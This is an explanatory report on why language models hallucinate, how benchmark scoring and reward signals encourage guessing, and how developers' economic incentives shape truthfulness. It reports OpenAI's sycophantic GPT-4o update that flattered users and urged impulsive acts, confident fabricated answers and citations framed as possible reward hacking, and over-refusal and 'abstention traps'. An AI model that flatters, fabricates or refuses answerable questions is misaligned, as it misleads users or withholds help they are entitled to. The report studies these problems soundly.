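# Usefulness, truthfulness and the incentives of language model developers

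## Where usefulness and truthfulness conflict

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on language models, and so do its rivals from Google and Anthropic. People ask these chatbots for facts, computer code, and advice on their health or marriages. The companies earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on the models, so they want systems that answer readily and that people enjoy using. They also want systems that do not state falsehoods.

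Usefulness here means how much a model's answers help users do what they want. This differs from how much users like the answers or how often they return, though likes and return visits are much easier to count. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements and showing uncertainty where it exists. For most questions, a good answer is both useful and truthful. The difficult cases are those where a developer can increase one only by reducing the other, or where a false answer pleases people more than a true one.

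### How a language model is made

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text from the words before it, and the developer adjusts the model whenever the prediction is off. The resulting base model writes fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, none of this text is labelled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows rules, but no rule determines a stranger's birthday. If the date appears only once in the text, or never, the model has no pattern to go on, though a date is still likely to come next in the sentence.

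This is one cause of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, showed mathematically that ordinary pretraining leads to such errors even when every sentence in the text is true. Real text also contains mistakes, which models repeat. Developers therefore first affect truthfulness when they decide which sources to collect and what to filter out.

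Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then gives the model prompts, scores the responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

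A good deal rides on these choices. If the ideal responses never include "I don't know", the model has little reason to produce it. If the signal for being liked weighs more than the signal for being correct, training will favour likeable errors. Developers can also push the other way. For GPT-5, the model family it released in August 2025, OpenAI gave the model tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting as much, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and known limitations.)

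OpenAI next evaluates the candidate model by running it on fixed sets of test questions, having experienced staff chat with it, and checking it for dangerous behaviour. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The developer has to decide which of these results can stop a launch. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, not to block releases. In the same post, it promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold a model back.

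After releasing a model, the developer still sets the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and decides whether it can search the web and which customers get which model.

### Four conflicts

The clearest conflict arises when a model must either guess or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, without marking any of them as a guess. His birthday is in the autumn. A user who wants a date gets nothing from "I don't know", while a guess has some chance of being right, in this case about 1 in 365. Whether the guess is worth having depends on how much a wrong date would harm the user and on whether the answer is marked as a guess.

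A different problem arises when the user is mistaken and the model can either agree or correct them. Agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice is known as sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and the new version went along with users' doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In its early assessment OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update within days. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, and a person with a false belief may well like having it confirmed. Correcting the belief is usually more useful in the strict sense, since few plans benefit from resting on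 a mistake, but rewarding models for users' approval encourages them to agree. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its published rules for model behaviour in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises.

A warm tone can conflict with truthfulness even when a model isn't simply agreeing with the user. Suppose a user writes that her dog died overnight of a twisted stomach, and asks whether a vet could have saved him that evening. A vet quite possibly could have. Answering only "yes" would be cruel, but the kinder reply that nothing would have made a difference is probably false. An answer can be both gentle and honest, but it is harder to write, and a developer who trains for warmth without also checking for truth may get the kind falsehood. Some users do value warmth. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models,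 quoted a Reddit user who missed GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it and who had relied on it for "emotional nuance". That is one person's comment, and it is not evidence on whether warmer models make more false statements.

The fourth conflict is between a fast, cheap answer and a checked one. GPT-5 came as a quick model for most questions and a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it replies, with a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the system card, gives error figures for both on prompts typical of real conversations. The quick model made at least one major factual error in 11.6% of its responses, and the slower model did so in 4.8%. The slower model also made more correct claims per response, 7.2 compared with 5.9. Users of the slower model therefore wait longer but get no less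 correct information, and OpenAI pays for the extra computing.

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped sending free users' questions to the reasoning model automatically, though they could still select it by hand. OpenAI's stated reason, in a release note quoted by Gizmodo, was "To maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a *WIRED* report in which an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. The Decoder added that these models cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI told *WIRED* that free users preferred the standard chat. All of these explanations may be true, but the claim about daily users rests on a single source.

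The gap between paying and free users has persisted, although the free product has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares two new models with the one they replaced, using prompts chosen to provoke errors. Sol, the model for paying users, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three sets of prompts. Luna, the model for free users, made over 60% fewer on medical, legal and financial prompts but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. By late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users had Luna by default and could choose "Think" for harder questions, while paying users had stronger models and a wider choice of thinking levels.

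### Refusing too often, and improvements that serve both aims

A model that never hallucinates would be easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Nobody would pay for a model this limited. When a model refuses a question about a drug interaction that it could have answered correctly, the user loses a useful answer and may turn to a worse source. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a test of short factual questions, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum.

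Safety refusals raise a similar problem. Developers used to train models either to help fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI concedes that this works badly in fields such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one may be dangerous. It trained the GPT-5 models to give as much help as its safety rules allow.

Many improvements involve no conflict between usefulness and truthfulness. A model with more knowledge can answer more questions and needs to guess at fewer. Web search has a similar effect. OpenAI tested its 2025 models on open-ended factual prompts, including requests for biographies, and measured the share of false claims in the responses. Without browsing, the highest rate among seven models was 37.7% (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). With browsing, which was reported for five of the seven, no rate was above 5.7% (OpenAI, *Average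 Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). However, search takes time and money, and it sometimes finds nothing, so the model again has to guess or abstain.

### The measures, worked through on two models

The conflict looks larger or smaller depending on what one counts. Suppose a model can answer each question in a set correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
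- Error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly.
- Hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions that it did not get right, that is, wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained). It measures how often the model gives a false answer when it has no correct one to give.
- Net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with abstentions counting as zero.

The meaning of "hallucination rate" varies, even within a single OpenAI system card. For SimpleQA it means the error rate as defined in this report, and elsewhere it means the share of individual claims that are false.

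SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with one undisputed answer that never changes. One asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). OpenAI mostly kept questions that had made one of two earlier models hallucinate, so models score far lower on the test than they would on questions from ordinary conversation. In 2025 the company published results for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, often shortened to GPT-5-mini. Neither could search the web. The first three rows below come from OpenAI, and the last two are calculated from them.

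| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Hallucination rate | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% |
| Net score | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |

The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but the newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, does much better on error rate, hallucination rate and net score. On the full set of questions, the newer model would give roughly 90 fewer right answers and 2,100 fewer wrong ones. It scores higher overall once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. Many published rankings set that penalty at zero, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model optimized only for expected score under such a rule should never abstain.

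Error rate and net score can also mislead. A model that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would be useless, but it would score zero on both measures, better than either of OpenAI's models. No single measure here captures both usefulness and truthfulness, so it makes sense to report accuracy and error rate together.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a perfectly calibrated model gives with 75% confidence, three quarters are correct. In 2024, OpenAI asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that it was consistently higher than their accuracy. It also asked a model each question 100 times and found that the answers that came up most often were more likely to be right.

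The table doesn't show which of the two models is better calibrated, because measuring calibration requires a confidence level for each answer. If o4-mini had given every answer a confidence of 24%, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated and still wrong three times out of four. Calibration is useful to a developer because a model with reliable confidence levels can abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold the developer sets. Post-training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 result showing that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals.

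These models are old, and the comparison is only an illustration. It also doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, because gpt-5-thinking-mini is a new model rather than a version of o4-mini that doesn't guess. The pattern is different for the larger models, where accuracy rose slightly while errors fell. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong on the same test, against 54% and 46% for its predecessor, o3.

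### Whether incentives change what developers release

These scores don't explain why OpenAI released o4-mini when it guessed so often. OpenAI may have wanted a high place in accuracy rankings, or it may not yet have known how to train a small model to abstain well. The causal question is whether the same company with the same technology would release a more truthful model if its incentives (benchmarks, revenue, user feedback, disclosure rules and legal liability) were different.

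Several kinds of evidence bear on this conflict. Theorists can work out which behaviour a scoring rule or liability rule favours, but not whether any company responds to it. In experiments, researchers change one part of a model's training and measure the effect on truthfulness, or test which answers users reward. Benchmarks and audits of consumer chatbots count errors in released products but do not identify their cause. Case reports give the most direct evidence of developers' decisions, but there are few of them, and the companies involved often wrote them. Company documents set out what developers say they aim for, and legal records show who has been held responsible for a model's false statements.

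## Theory: why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) explains hallucination in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes factual errors, and the tests later used to compare models give developers little reason to train models not to guess. The article grew out of the 2025 preprint on why models hallucinate, and three of the article's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The pretraining step rests on theorems. The testing step combines simple arithmetic about scores with a claim about how companies behave, which is much harder to establish than the arithmetic.

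### Why a base model makes things up

The proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which the authors assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write. Count a statement as valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

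error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When falsehoods far outnumber valid statements and δ is small, the model writes falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements in the pile.

The sorting can go wrong in two ways, and each leads to the factor of two. First, the model may accept a falsehood. That falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Second, the model may reject some valid statements because it gives each of them a very low probability. If they make up 30% of the training text, they are 15% of the pile. About 30% of a calibrated model's output must then be low-probability statements, and valid ones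 can account for only a small part of that 30%, so most of it must be false.

Birthdays are an extreme case of the theorem. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model that never abstains spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct one, and misclassifies half the examples. The theorem therefore implies an error rate of at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

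The bound is useful only when δ is small. δ compares training text with the model's own output, using a sample of each. It is the difference between the shares of the two samples to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Pretraining reduces this difference, because while it remains, simply scaling the model's high probabilities up or down could improve its predictions. This kind of calibration concerns what the model writes, not the confidence it reports in an answer. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is large and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-trained assistant should be badly calibrated in this sense. Their theorem therefore explains where errors come from without implying that post-training cannot remove them.

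For facts that follow no pattern, a further theorem relates the error rate to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The article calls this the hallucination rate, but it is the error rate in the sense used here.) The model could memorize the birthdays it has seen once, but their share indicates how many it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five sightings on a birdwatcher's list is of a species listed only once, roughly one in five future sightings will be of a new species.

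The full bound holds with 99% probability and subtracts three corrections: the miscalibration δ, a small term for the number of possible wrong answers (2/364 for birthdays), and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration and 100 million birthday examples, the 20% becomes 18%. With one million, it falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly the share of facts that appear only once, so nobody could prove a much higher bound in this setting.

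The theory uses a simplified setting in which each answer is random and unrelated to the others, each fact can be written in only one way, and the training examples contain the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real training data do not match users' questions like this, but they expect a mismatch to increase errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, had no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia. The *Nature* version divides statements directly into valid and false ones, and it adds prompts and abstention. According to the article, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between calibration, one-off facts and errors.

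Facts that appear only once in the training text cannot explain every hallucination. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals appear in the text so often. But they often invent book and article references, even though authors publicize their work and most references appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model storing titles less reliably than a database would. They similarly attribute miscounted letters to language models processing text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

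### The arithmetic of guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Whether this benefits the developer depends partly on how tests score "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Abstaining therefore always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of earning a point, so guessing has a higher expected score however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

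Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering scores c − (1 − c)L on average. This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 1 in 365 | 60% confident | 80% confident |
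|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A penalty of 1 gives the net score. At a penalty of 9, a model that is 80% sure should abstain. A tester can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Setting t to 0.75, for example, is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

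Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and the theory of when a classifier should decline to answer dates from at least 1970. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty varies with the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator, and a model can't adapt to an unstated penalty.

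### How popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. These include GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. The graders are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore easily score lower than a response containing hallucinations.

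The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. Stanford's HELM project, which supplied half of them, also runs tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. One asks who probably planted a bomb when witnesses saw a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene, but that test is on a separate safety leaderboard. Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of the nine, which suggests that these scores matter to them.

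Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a well-calibrated model can still get most questions wrong.

### The four-model experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 to show how a scoring rule could discourage a developer from adopting a fix that works. The fix was a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". The table gives each result without and then with the check. The error rates are calculated from the article's scores.

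| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Error rate, no rule stated | Score at L = 0, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

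The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

The improvement at zero penalty came from a different procedure. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so the check picked the better of two answers instead of withholding one. Abstaining still loses points on an accuracy test. The experiment shows that a developer can have a model that abstains when errors are penalized and guesses when told to, without giving up any accuracy. Just asking for a best guess in the prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 37% to 46% and moved GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini.

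An unstated penalty can also favour the check. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to the ordinary answers, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores. A benchmark with an unstated penalty for errors would therefore already encourage a developer to adopt the check. Stating the rule mainly helps by letting one model do well on both kinds of test.

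Even though the prompt included the rule, all four models without the check scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections to the theory

People rarely include a scoring rule when they ask a chatbot a question, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model that does well under stated rules can follow instructions about risk, but without such instructions it may still answer a question about a drug dose no more cautiously than one about a film. Kalai and colleagues suggest that testers could also set unstated penalties to suit each question, though someone would then have to judge how harmful each mistake is. A business that builds on a model could use a stated threshold outside tests by writing it into the model's standing instructions.

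The division into right, wrong and withheld answers is also crude. "Probably 3 July, but check" is a guess with a warning, and it may be more useful than a bare date or a refusal. A long answer about a medical condition can contain forty correct claims and one dangerous error. The authors mention hedged answers as something future tests should handle, but for now the theory fits short factual questions best.

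A more serious gap is the lack of evidence about how scores affect companies' decisions. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize for benchmark scores throughout development, from choosing data to choosing an architecture. This is plausible, but they offer no case in which a company rejected a fix because it lowered accuracy. Their experiment shows which version of a model a scoring rule ranks higher, but a company may choose a version for other reasons. It may also have reasons besides benchmarks to want guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident ones, and better benchmarks would not change that preference. Researchers could measure whether developers changed their models after some benchmarks began to penalize errors. OpenAI also has an interest in a theory that places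 much of the blame on the whole field's tests.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model may invent a reference because it cannot recall the real one or because its training rewarded it for answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't measure how much each contributes.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the preprint, goes further and argues that hallucination is inherent in models that generate text, and that incentives can shape a model's behaviour but cannot connect it to facts. This is a lopsided reading of the theory, half of which is about pretraining and has nothing to do with scoring. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The rebuttal does identify a real assumption behind that claim, because a confidence threshold is useful only if the model has a decent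 estimate of its own chance of being right and acts on it.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

Researchers have tested this assumption, with mixed results. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with a single exception. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found almost no response when they gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. The prompts may explain some of the difference. The *Nature* prompt stated the confidence below which the model should abstain, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out the threshold.

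Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, studied whether models act on the confidence they report. Their ten models also kept answering under heavy penalties. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, replacing an answer with an abstention whenever the model's stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from −0.69 to almost zero. So the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but mostly failed to act on it. That information was still poor, since no model scored above zero, the score for never answering, and Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on a test where it was usually wrong.

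Even when a model abstains, it may be reacting to the wording rather than the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that worked on other models but had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B. With the threshold set at 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the two effects in 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule. These models are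 far smaller than those in the *Nature* experiment, so the result is only weak evidence about those. But it shows that a test with stated rules needs to use several thresholds and check that the model's decisions change with them.

### Training models to abstain

Training can encourage guessing more directly than benchmarks do. A common method for training models on mathematics and other checkable questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favours guessing in the same way as an accuracy benchmark. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus L for a wrong one. They trained several copies of a small model on logic puzzles, changing almost nothing between copies except the penalty.

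With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. This is good evidence that rewards shape guessing as the theory describes, at least in a small model on puzzles with clear answers.

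On harder mathematics problems, a different small model gave far fewer right answers when the penalty was large. Without a penalty, it got 11.4% of the problems wrong. A penalty of 1 cut this to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only about one point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. A developer who wants a useful model therefore has good reason to choose a moderate penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

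A fixed reward can also teach a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, the model gives only wrong answers or abstentions to many questions, so abstaining always scores better, and the model stops attempting them before it has learned to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar drift in models that search for information, because refusing takes less work than a search with several steps. Its method lowers the reward for refusing when the model has a good chance of finding the answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) also adjusts the reward to how well the model can answer each question, and it penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones.

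These methods mostly build a single attitude to risk into a model, whereas following a stated rule requires one model to adjust its caution to the rule. Early attempts at this failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward, and divides by their spread. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. The rewards are 1 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 1 and −9 with a penalty of 9, but the algorithm turns both pairs into +1 and −1. Dividing by the spread removes the difference between the penalties, so the model gets little information that one rule calls for more caution than the other.

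He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties to keep training stable. They then trained a small model on prompts that stated a range of accuracy targets. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust to the target, though on average it still missed the 90% target.

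Moon's attempt used a different method, and the result was brittle. One small model learned to abstain on 99% of questions at a stated threshold of 75%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model went back to answering more than 90% of them.

Recalling obscure facts, as in the birthday example, remains the hardest case. The larger of He and colleagues' two models scored −0.13 on a revised version of SimpleQA across the range of targets, compared with −0.31 after ordinary training. This was a clear improvement, but the model would still have scored higher by never answering. He and colleagues suggest that errors here more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model with less information for choosing which questions to attempt.

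## Theory: who pays for a false answer

Developers can train a model, at least roughly, to abstain when its confidence is low, but they still have to choose the threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does, and an error often harms the user more than the developer.

In an example with invented numbers, a correct answer is worth 1 to both the user and the developer, and an abstention is worth nothing to either. The user loses 3 from an error, because she acts on it, while the developer loses only 0.5 in goodwill. By the threshold formula L/(1 + L), the developer gains on average from answering when the model is more than 33% confident, but the user gains only when it is more than 75% confident. Between those thresholds, the developer gains from an answer and the user loses. At 50% confidence, for example, the developer gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average and the user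 loses 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The example assumes that the user can't see the model's confidence. If the answer came marked "about 50% sure", she could check it or ignore it, and her loss would be much smaller. The example also assumes that the developer loses nothing when the model abstains. If the developer lost 0.2 for each "I don't know", because some users give up on the product, its threshold would drop to 20%. If it lost 0.5 each time, it would do best to have the model answer everything.

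### Errors that users never notice

An error could cost the developer 0.5 on average because it loses 5 in future profit each time a user notices an error and leaves, but users notice only one error in ten. If users noticed six in ten, the average error would cost it 3, and its threshold would match the user's. Reputation therefore protects users from errors only to the extent that they notice them, whereas they always notice an abstention.

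How often users find out that an answer was false depends on the question. Economists distinguish goods that buyers can inspect beforehand, such as clothes, from goods whose quality they discover by using them, such as wine. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) credits Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) with adding "credence goods", whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Users discover that code crashes by running it, much as they discover that wine is bad by drinking it. Medical advice is closer to a credence good, since a patient who recovers slowly can't easily tell whether the advice was to blame. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, makes the same point about hospital patients. Developers may therefore lose least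 from medical errors, even though these can harm users most.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that higher accuracy encourages people to rely on a model uncritically, which could make errors harder to notice. Suppose users catch half the mistakes of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, but stop checking once it is wrong only 6% of the time. Undetected mistakes would then rise from 5 to 6 per hundred answers. The paper's case for this possibility is conceptual.

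Hidden quality can also keep good products off the market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows this with used cars. In its example, the cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. These average 0.5, so buyers will pay only 0.75. At that price, owners withdraw the best of these cars, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

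Akerlof's analysis of used cars applies only partly to chatbots, because a developer offers the same model to millions of people and outsiders can test it. But he also argued that when buyers judge by a group average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, and this does apply to chatbots. If people conclude that "AI makes things up", a developer that halves its errors improves its rivals' reputation along with its own. Users may also trust AI too much. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, notes that they may treat AI output like a traditional source of information. If they do, a careless developer benefits from trust that other sources earned.

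### Reputation, liability and penalties that are too high

Akerlof lists brand names, guarantees and licensing among the remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A brand name lets disappointed customers avoid the seller in future. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. By that logic, a developer has less reason to protect its reputation with free users, who bring in little money, than with businesses that pay it every month.

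Liability directly raises the cost of an error. *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021) cites an earlier theoretical result that even a monopolist will serve customers efficiently and without fraud if it is liable for inadequate treatment. The result is about experts who sell treatments, and it requires someone to establish that the treatment was inadequate. A chatbot user would also have to discover the error and show that it caused the harm, so liability is weakest for errors that are hard to notice.

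Liability can also make the developer too cautious. In the example, if the developer had to repay the user's whole loss, each error would cost it 3.5 and its threshold would be 78%. That is slightly above the user's own 75% and well above the 64% that is best for the two of them together, because the developer would bear the entire loss but receive only half the benefit of a right answer. If heavier damages raised the cost of an error to 9, the threshold would be 90%. The model would then withhold answers in which it was 85% confident, although each would have been worth 0.40 to the user on average. In an extreme case, Mohamadi and colleagues' small model learned to abstain on every puzzle when the penalty was 20.

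### Whether good developers would publish their error rates

Better-informed buyers would narrow the gap without any lawsuits, and developers with low error rates have a reason to inform them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that sellers would disclose the quality of their products even if no law required it. In its example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and may be vague or silent about the number inside but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

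If three chatbots have error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the developer of the best one publishes its rate to stand out. Buyers then expect chatbots with unpublished rates to be worse, which gives the developer at 10% a reason to publish too, and soon only the worst rate is unpublished. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so he discloses everything.

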